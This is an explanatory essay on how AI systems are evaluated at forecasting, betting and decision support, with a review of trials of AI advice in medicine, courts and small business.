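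A government can learn more by testing a system on its own cases before relying on it, as Amsterdam did with a model for screening welfare applications. It can also ask the system to forecast a policy's effects, because a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong even when people disagree about whether the policy was a good idea.

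## Forecasts checked against what happened

Forecasting can test how AI systems cope with missing facts and interacting causes, without anyone having to judge how wise their answers sound. For example, a system could forecast how many former residents of a closed care home will be in hospital six months later. It would have to weigh many causes at once, including the residents' health, the quality of their new homes and how bad the winter will be. The forecast can then be checked by counting, even if councillors argue for years about whether they were right to close the home.

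The answer to a forecasting question also can't be in a model's training data if the event hasn't happened yet. Some papers have tested language models on questions with known outcomes and claimed that the models beat top forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis from the forecasting platform Metaculus, treats those claims as inconclusive because many of the papers report problems with leaked information.

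### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% isn't simply right or wrong, so researchers often use the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Under this rule, exaggerating confidence raises (worsens) a forecaster's average score. If some kind of event happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who says 100% will average 0.30.

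The score also rewards telling cases apart, which calibration alone does not measure. Suppose 30 of 100 residents fall ill after a move. A forecaster who gives each resident a 30% chance gets an average score of 0.21. A better-informed forecaster might give 50 frail residents a 50% chance each and everyone else 10%. If 25 of the frail residents and 5 of the others fall ill, both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the better-informed one scores 0.17. Easy questions also produce low scores, so forecasters can be compared fairly only on the same questions.

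### Formulas, experts and superforecasters

The human baseline for forecasting is lower than many people expect. *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (Paul Meehl, 1954) reviewed about twenty studies that compared professionals' predictions, such as how students would do at college, with those of simple formulas. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were clearly better in 63, professionals in 8, and the two were about equal in 65.

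A formula gives the same facts the same weight every time, whereas a tired or distracted expert may not. But a formula can leave out an obvious fact. In Meehl's example, a formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. A language model can read about the broken leg, so it could in principle combine a formula's use of past frequencies with an expert's attention to the particular case.

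Political experts did no better than Meehl's professionals. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 of them over about two decades and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the forecasts were barely better than chance and worse than simple extrapolations from past data. In later tournaments with thousands of volunteers, he and his colleagues found a small group, whom they called superforecasters, who kept forecasting much better than everyone else. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

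Superforecasters aren't always more accurate than subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions about the near future. Superforecasters are still a demanding baseline for AI, since they are far more accurate than the typical official whose job includes forecasting.

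### Why children's lives are hard to predict

More data and better algorithms don't always make people's lives more predictable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers used data from a long-running American study to try to predict six outcomes for families when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction, and whether the child's main carer lost a job. They had nearly 13,000 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine.

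Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, scored the entries on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for every child. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A basic model with four variables, three of them about the mother, did almost as well.

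To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. The data lacked some important facts. For example, a parent might die after the last survey, or a neighbour might help with homework when no survey had asked about neighbours. Even when the data included the relevant facts, there might be too few similar families for an algorithm to learn how those facts related to the outcomes.

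A better algorithm or data on more families could help with the shortage of examples, but neither could reveal a death that hadn't happened yet. The teams worked before today's language models existed, but a language model given the same files would lack the same facts. This is a reason to be cautious about the scores that some child-protection agencies use to decide which families to investigate.

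### AI systems draw level on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet. It has two types of question, dataset and market, and each counts for half of the overall score. A program writes the dataset questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices. The market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, for which past figures are less useful.

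*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the test and found that models did worse than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's later report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave GPT-4.5 a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

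AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than forecast. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

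"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the results are compatible with equal accuracy, but they don't show that the two are equal. The superforecasters' answers also date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems are being compared with a human baseline that hasn't been updated in two years. The company has a commercial interest in this objection, but it is reasonable, and the institute has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

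The market half of the test is also weaker evidence of original judgement than it first appears, because forecasters receive the current market price, which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the entrants with enough resolved questions scored worse than that price, and that none reliably beat it after a correction for the large number of comparisons. A program that only copied the price would therefore have ranked very high. The superforecasters didn't reliably beat the price either, so this doesn't show that people are better.

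### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by giving the same questions to AI systems and to ten of its professional forecasters, or Pros, at the same time. It hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the scores in the table, which compare a team of leading bots with the team of Pros. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

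| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then nearly caught up with the Pros. On the 99 questions the two teams shared in spring, the Pros did better on 64%, but many of the bots' wins were larger, according to Metaculus. Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, though only four did in summer.

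Adding more bots to the team doesn't help indefinitely. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, because the weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

Metaculus also entered 65 of its own bots in spring, which ran various models with the same simple instructions. Each bot read a news summary, considered how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the event might or might not occur, and then gave a probability. The bot with GPT-5.2 averaged 8.62 points against the other Metaculus bots, and the one with OpenAI's o3, a model about eight months older, averaged 8.46. Each average has a margin of error of more than three points, so the newer model could be modestly better, but it did not show the kind of large gain seen on mathematics tests.

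For the first time in the tournament's history, none of these simple bots reached the top ten. This suggests that much of the recent progress has come from the research tools and procedures that developers build around the models. If so, an organisation that just asks a chatbot for a probability is unlikely to match the accuracy of the winning systems.

### The first AI win in a Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup, a more public contest, invites both new and experienced forecasters to answer a fresh set of topical questions each week. Hindustan Times reported that an AI system won a seasonal Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Questions included the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand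 dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind as the systems improved. Even so, he compares tournaments like the Cup to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions cover only a few months. The regular contest with the Pros is stronger evidence, because both sides answer the same questions and Metaculus picks the bot team by its results on other questions.

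Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI systems would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. A tie is compatible with that prediction, but we would also expect one just before AI moved ahead. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would pass the Pros by mid-2027. If the bot team's score instead stays near zero for several more seasons, Narayanan and Kapoor will have a much stronger case that skilled people were already forecasting nearly as well as possible.

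### A season of football bets

Good forecasts are useful only if somebody acts on them sensibly. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, tested this by having five models bet their way through the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, the top division of English football. Each model started with the equivalent of £100,000 and went through the same cycle about 120 times:

1. It saw the day's matches and the bookmakers' odds.
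2. It could write code to analyse thirty years of results and detailed statistics on players.
3. It placed at least one bet, which could be as small as a penny.
4. It received the results, its winnings and the latest data, and moved on to the next matchday.

Each model played the season five times. All of them lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
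|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

The benchmark takes its name from John Kelly, who in 1956 worked out how much to bet in order to make money grow fastest in the long run. Let p be the probability of winning and r the profit on each pound staked if the bet wins. The best share of one's money to stake is:

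f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

For a bet that doubles the stake, r is 1. A bettor with a 60% chance of winning should therefore stake 20% of her money each time. The table below shows what happens to £100 after 100 such bets. In the middle column, her 60% estimate is right and she wins 60 bets. In the last column, the real chance is 50% and she wins 50.

| Share staked on each bet | Her 60% was right | The real chance was 50% |
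|---|---|---|
| 10% | £450 | £61 |
| 20% | £749 | £13 |
| 40% | £78 | 2p |
| 60% | 2p | Nothing |

If she stakes 40%, she loses money even though her probability is exactly right, because each loss leaves her with less to stake on the next bet. A small error in the probability also does much more damage when the stakes are high. Professional gamblers therefore often stake only a fraction of Kelly's amount. A Brier score measures how good each forecast is, but it doesn't detect this kind of mistake, because it treats every forecast separately and a bad score doesn't reduce what the forecaster can stake next.

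Nearly every model discussed Kelly's rule, but many didn't follow it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for calculating its stakes but never used it, because it kept making formatting errors. It then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Claudius, the shopkeeping model, had a similar gap between what it could explain and what it did.

The models also adapted poorly. Luton Town had just been promoted and had not played in the top division since 1992, so the Premier League data contained none of its matches, an extreme case of distribution shift. In one run, GLM-5 identified the problem and stopped betting on Luton, but kept betting freely on the two other promoted teams. Runs in which the model kept updating its methods lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs in which it never did.

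Inaccurate forecasts contributed more to the losses than bad staking did. Grady and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate than those implied by the odds. The bookmakers also kept a margin of about 5.3%, so a model that merely matched the market would have lost money. This partly explains the apparent conflict with ForecastBench, where copying the market price earns an excellent score. But a model that staked a penny on every matchday would have lost almost nothing and finished ahead of all five averages. In one run, GPT-5.4 eventually determined that it had no advantage and switched to penny bets.

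KellyBench uses a past season, so the models may have memorized some of the results. GPT-5.4 wrote that Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, but that it had to rely on its statistical model, as the rules required. Using memorized results would have raised the returns, so it can't explain the losses. How well people would have done is less clear, because Grady and colleagues base their comparison with human experts on a 52-point rubric for betting strategies. Opus 4.6 got the highest score on it, 26.5%.

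The models date from early 2026 or before, and some newer systems seem to make money. Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch's AI had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio of bets on Kalshi, a prediction market, and that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But people whose systems lost everything have little reason to tell a journalist, so the reported successes are a poor guide to the average, as with the surviving investment funds that Hogarth and colleagues described.

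### What a forecast leaves out

In all these contests, the organisers had already done some of the messy work by choosing the questions and writing exact rules for deciding the answers. A council has to think to ask whether staff will leave the care home before anyone can forecast how many will go. De Neufville argues that a probability on its own is also hard to use, because decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it.

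The council also needs to compare what would happen if the home closed with what would happen if it stayed open. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an article on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought AI systems had probably improved since then but were still worse than the best superforecasters.

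Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the council. Suppose residents of homes that close go into hospital more often. The closures may have harmed them, or councils may tend to close homes whose residents are already in poor health. Nobody can rerun the year with the home left open to find out. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. The game allows a clean test of causal forecasting, but not of how well the skill carries over to a real town.

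Forecasters also struggle when the future stops resembling the past. According to Astral Codex Ten, both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. The usual method of starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting a little may work badly in a field that changes so fast. But these errors tend to be correlated, so several years of them may amount to one large mistake rather than many independent ones.

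A forecast cannot determine what the council's goal should be. Two councillors can accept the same estimate that closing the home will save £2 million and send four more residents to hospital, and still vote differently.

People also react to forecasts, whereas the results of a completed football season are already fixed. If the council publishes an 80% chance that the home will close, nurses may look for other jobs and families may move their relatives out, until the home has to close. The forecast would then get a good Brier score because it helped cause the closure, much as the typhoid physician caused the illness he predicted.

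## Randomised trials in clinics, courts and small businesses

A good forecast or diagnosis helps only if the person who receives it then makes a better decision. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which people get an AI system. The two groups should then be alike apart from the AI and some random variation, so a large enough difference in their results is evidence that the AI caused it. But a trial tests the model together with the software, the training and the users' habits.

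Trials are also slow. Some of the results described here came out only in the summer of 2026, but all the trials used GPT-4, closely related models or rival models of about the same age. They are therefore better evidence of how people use an AI system's advice than of how good that advice is now.

### How the right diagnosis got lost

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having the symptoms described in a short text. There were ten scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to say what care they needed, from self-care at home to an ambulance, and name the conditions they were considering.

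Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right service. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which can search the internet), or a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

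The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models. This lets us see where the correct answers disappeared.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full text | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

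The first loss happened because participants often didn't give the models enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important symptoms, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", a minor detail in the participant's message. Two participants described bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

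The second loss was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalised, so participants could have roughly doubled their score by copying down everything the model suggested.

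The same scoring rule may overstate the models' performance in the first row, because a model working alone can easily name more conditions than a person would bother to write down. But it can't explain why the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who had AI. If a third of the AI users named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have.

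AI made no detectable difference to which service people chose. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, while the models alone averaged 56.3%. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious their condition was.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the model's help.

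An exam question supplies the facts and sends the answer to a marker, so it skips both of the steps at which the participants lost the diagnosis. The effect is easy to see if we treat the final success rate as a chain. On average, the models knew a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, about 72% of that knowledge made it into the conversation, and about half of that reached the final answer:

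0.95 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 34%

Perfect medical knowledge would raise the result only to 36%. Getting 90% of the knowledge into the conversation would raise it to 43%, and getting participants to keep three-quarters of the correct suggestions would raise it to 51%. The steps aren't really independent, but the calculation shows why improving an already high exam score would help little.

Simulated patients were a poor stand-in for real people, even though the test involved a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, using the same scenarios and the same three models as advisers. These patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did. They named the right conditions in different scenarios than people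 did.

This is likely because a language model playing a patient reads the whole scenario carefully and reports it in an orderly way. Some human participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one seems to have withheld information to test the model. Laban and colleagues' experiments with split-up problems also used a simulated user, so they may underestimate how much gets lost.

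Bean and colleagues paid healthy people £2.25 each to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their illness better or worse. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and newer models would probably lose less at the first step, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in Li and colleagues' tests. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users will do any better.

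### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

A trained clinician should be better than a patient at noticing which facts matter. At Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and no senior doctor to consult. In 2024, Penda gave its staff an AI tool that responded only when asked for help. They used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*.

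The next version, AI Consult, didn't wait. It sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o whenever she finishes an important part of the record, and shows one of three signals:

- A green tick means that the model found no problem.
- A yellow bell means that it has a suggestion, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- A red warning appears on the screen, and she must acknowledge it before continuing.

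The clinician can still disregard the advice. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. A yellow alert showed that his heart rate was fast, with a prompt to check his heart. She heard an unusual sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without an AI support tool across 39,849 patient visits. Penda, the clinic operator, had in effect randomly selected half of the clinicians at each clinic to be given the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reduction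 in treatment errors was roughly one for every 14 visits, which implies that about 49% of visits with the tool had such an error, compared with 57% without it.

The physicians who gave these ratings saw only the notes, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so part of the improvement may come from clinicians recording good care they would have given anyway. The physicians also agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether a treatment was an error. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-authored it.

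When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they were glad to get the medicine they wanted.

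AI Consult had little effect until Penda persuaded clinicians to use it. In the first month, it reduced treatment errors by only 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The tool also checked notes from the group without AI, but Penda hid those results from the clinicians. At first, both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red warning unresolved, so many clinicians with AI were missing or ignoring its advice. Penda then made the software faster, chose enthusiastic colleagues as coaches, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

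### Better notes without a clear benefit to patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial to test whether AI Consult benefited patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned the patients three and fourteen days after their visits and lost touch with only 90 of them.

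| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to follow the AI | Coaching and rankings | No added incentives |
| Diagnosis, judged from notes | 16% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high |
| Treatment, judged from notes | 13% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high |
| Patients who did badly, with AI | 3.8% not feeling better | 2.2% treatment failure |
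| Patients who did badly, without AI | 4.3% not feeling better | 2.0% treatment failure |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

Treatment failed for 102 patients in the AI group and 94 in the control group. Failure meant that within 14 days the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. But after Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in failures, but the figure applies to the adjusted odds, not the raw counts.

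The two results can point in opposite directions because the proportion of patients in the AI group differed between clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. The invented figures below show how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
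| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 100 (1%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

AI did better at each clinic but looks worse overall because most of its patients were at the clinic where failure was more common. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is very uncertain. The results are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase.

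That uncertainty comes mostly from how rare failures are. If 2% of 4,650 patients do badly, we expect about 93 failures in each group. Random variation typically moves such a count up or down by about its square root, which is roughly 10, and the gap between two such counts by about 14. The gap usually has to be twice that size, or about 27 failures, before researchers call it statistically significant. A tool that prevented one failure in five would prevent only about 19, so this trial would probably miss it. (In practice, the threshold is even higher, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.)

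Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a remarkable effect for an on-screen tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a more realistic effect would take about 139,000 people. His colleague Alastair Denniston says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that go away by themselves, so even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning may barely change how many recover. This makes the feedback too noisy to show whether a better decision helped.

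Better notes will not necessarily make patients healthier. The trial detected no change in several things that AI might have been expected to improve, including whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly and whether they diagnosed high blood pressure. However, spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient, while the AI cost 4 cents.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the model's red warnings from the trial and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified only 28.4% of the time. Even perfect warnings would have had limited effect if clinicians had responded to them this way.

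### A chatbot for Pakistan's judges

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) studied what happens when judges use AI in their own work, which experiments comparing AI with judges on invented cases can't show. They ran the study in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that combines a GPT-4 model with a search engine covering about 128,000 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. It cites the passages it finds so that judges can check them.

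The researchers assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, to three groups by lot:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Extra logins | Extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work | 56 | 212 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | – | – |

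The study's strongest comparison is between the first two groups, because both had the same chatbot and only the course differed. The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments, and included a warning about invented citations. Judges who took it used JudgeGPT several times as much.

The course also steered judges towards using JudgeGPT to improve and summarize text, and away from asking it open-ended legal questions, where it is more likely to make things up. Across all the conversations, nearly 60% of prompts asked for an explanation of law or procedure. About a fifth asked the chatbot to write or edit something after the judge had apparently made the decision. In another fifth, an uncomfortably high share for a court, judges handed over more of their own work, for example by asking what the right decision was. Still, most judges used the chatbot mainly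 for tasks with a fairly clear goal and made the hard decisions themselves.

Mehmood and colleagues' most striking claim is that JudgeGPT with targeted training helped courts resolve more cases. They estimate that a district where 20% of judges had received both the tool and the training resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a gain of 6.3%. This estimate comes from comparing districts that had more judges in the first round of targeted training, in March 2024, with districts that had fewer. The researchers didn't compare the three groups because the court records end in December 2024, before the general-training and control groups had started their courses.

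This evidence is weaker. The number of early-trained judges in a district depends partly on how many had volunteered for the programme, and keen judges may work in courts that were improving anyway. The researchers found no sign that these districts were already improving faster than others before 2024, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The early judges also received the course and the chatbot together, so the case records can't be used to separate their effects.

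The effect is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced a 6.3% increase for the whole district, each of them must have resolved roughly 30% more cases. But over 40 weeks, judges with targeted training logged in fewer than 60 times on average, or about three times a fortnight. A smaller true effect seems more likely, although a tool can save a lot of time in a single session and trained judges may have passed useful habits on to their colleagues. The paper's estimate that each dollar spent saves the courts about $38.50 also depends on the 6.3% figure.

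It is also hard to tell whether the judges' decisions got better or worse. The rate of appeals within the trial courts fell by less than 1%, but appeals to the High Courts take years, so nobody yet knows how many of these decisions will be overturned. The researchers had a language model compare unlabelled opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. It rated the later opinion better about 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model about as often as with each other. These results make a serious decline in the writing unlikely, but a well-written opinion can still reach the wrong result.

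### Business advice in Kenya

An early trial of GPT-4 tested it on problems with even less definite answers. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant they could ask for business advice. The trial measured revenue and profit, which are easy to count, but the owners had to work out for themselves what was holding them back and what to do about it. Earlier trials had mostly tested AI on well-defined writing tasks.

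The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, could not rule out that the assistant had no effect on average. But in a later draft, Otis and colleagues report that businesses already doing well gained just over 15% from the assistant, while those doing badly ended up about 8% worse off.

Otis and colleagues found that the stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. The owners differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. Suppose the assistant gives two café owners the same generally sensible advice to cut prices, advertise, and add new dishes. One knows that her customers come for the location and would pay the same anyway, so she keeps her prices as they are. The other cuts her prices and loses money on every meal.

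Participants in Bean and colleagues' trial had a similar problem: they received several suggestions and could hardly tell which were right. In both trials, the final judgement, which depended most on local circumstances, fell to the person least equipped to make it. Revisiting the small-business trial, the HBS AI Institute asks whether someone who gets five ideas from AI and picks the wrong one is any better off than without AI.

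The split comes from comparing subgroups, which is less reliable than comparing everyone who had the assistant with everyone who didn't. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A newer assistant might ask about the café's customers before recommending a price cut. Repeating the trial with a newer assistant would show whether weaker businesses still lose out.

### Does a failure between person and system count against the AI?

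Poor results when people use AI may not show what the AI itself is capable of. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models could identify a relevant condition in almost every case, but the people using them failed to get that knowledge out of them. The paper also cites an experiment in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. If the problem is how people use the models, the remedy is better training and better-designed software. Pakistan's judges and Penda's clinicians both made more use of their AI once somebody had shown them how, although the models' underlying abilities were the same. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions adapt slowly even to good technology.

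The other answer is that dealing with people is part of the job. Patients don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors learn to ask. A doctor who waited for a complete history, or who mentioned the right diagnosis in passing between two wrong ones, would be a bad doctor however well she had done in her exams. On this view, the models' average score of 94.9% when tested alone overstates their ability, because doctors had already done the messy part by writing a clear scenario with all the necessary facts, which patients at home don't have.

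The second answer is more convincing for chatbots that give advice directly to the public, because the conversation is the whole product. The first is stronger when a trained professional gets a clear and correct warning and ignores it. In one case in the Penda study, a baby with low oxygen died after the system had repeatedly recommended giving oxygen. The model's advice was good, but the clinician may never have seen it, because early in the rollout the software didn't display warnings reliably.

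The distinction matters less for deciding whether to buy a system, since patients get the combined result either way, than for predicting what will improve. A better model could prompt for missing symptoms and identify its most likely suggestion, so losses of that kind may shrink quickly. But a clinician who sees six patients an hour would have no more time to read its advice.

The trials also lack a comparison with human advisers, which would help to settle the question. None of Bean and colleagues' participants spoke to a nurse or doctor, who might also have heard only half of the symptoms and had some of their advice ignored. If a nurse on the telephone had led 80% of callers to the right answer, the models' conversational skills would look poor. If she had managed only 40%, much of the loss would come from how people describe illness and take advice, whoever advises them.

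## Decision-support systems in hospitals

The trial at Penda's clinics enrolled patients for only a few months, at a single organisation. Hospital records can cover hundreds of thousands of patients at many sites, over years in which staff, treatments and software all change. They can therefore reveal faults too rare or too slow to develop for a trial to find. But records contain only what happened. If a warning leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient stays well, the record may look exactly like a false alarm. If deaths fall after a hospital installs a system, the records don't show how many patients would have died without it.

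Most decision-support systems with long track records are not language models. They are better evidence of how well a promising result holds up in other places than of what the newest AI can do.

### From a quiz show to cancer treatment

In 2011, IBM's Watson computer beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the best human players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Contestants hear an answer and must supply the question, which IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* calls a task of "seriously complicated cognition". The day after Watson's win, IBM announced in an advertisement that it was already exploring uses in health care, finance, law and academia (Lohr, 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*).

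Jeopardy! clues are full of wordplay, but each has an accepted response, and the host says at once whether a contestant has found it. Doctors choosing a cancer treatment often have no such answer to check against. IBM began working with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, in 2012, and later sold the result as Watson for Oncology. A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, and the system listed possible treatments, with the recommended ones in green, alternatives in orange and those to avoid in red.

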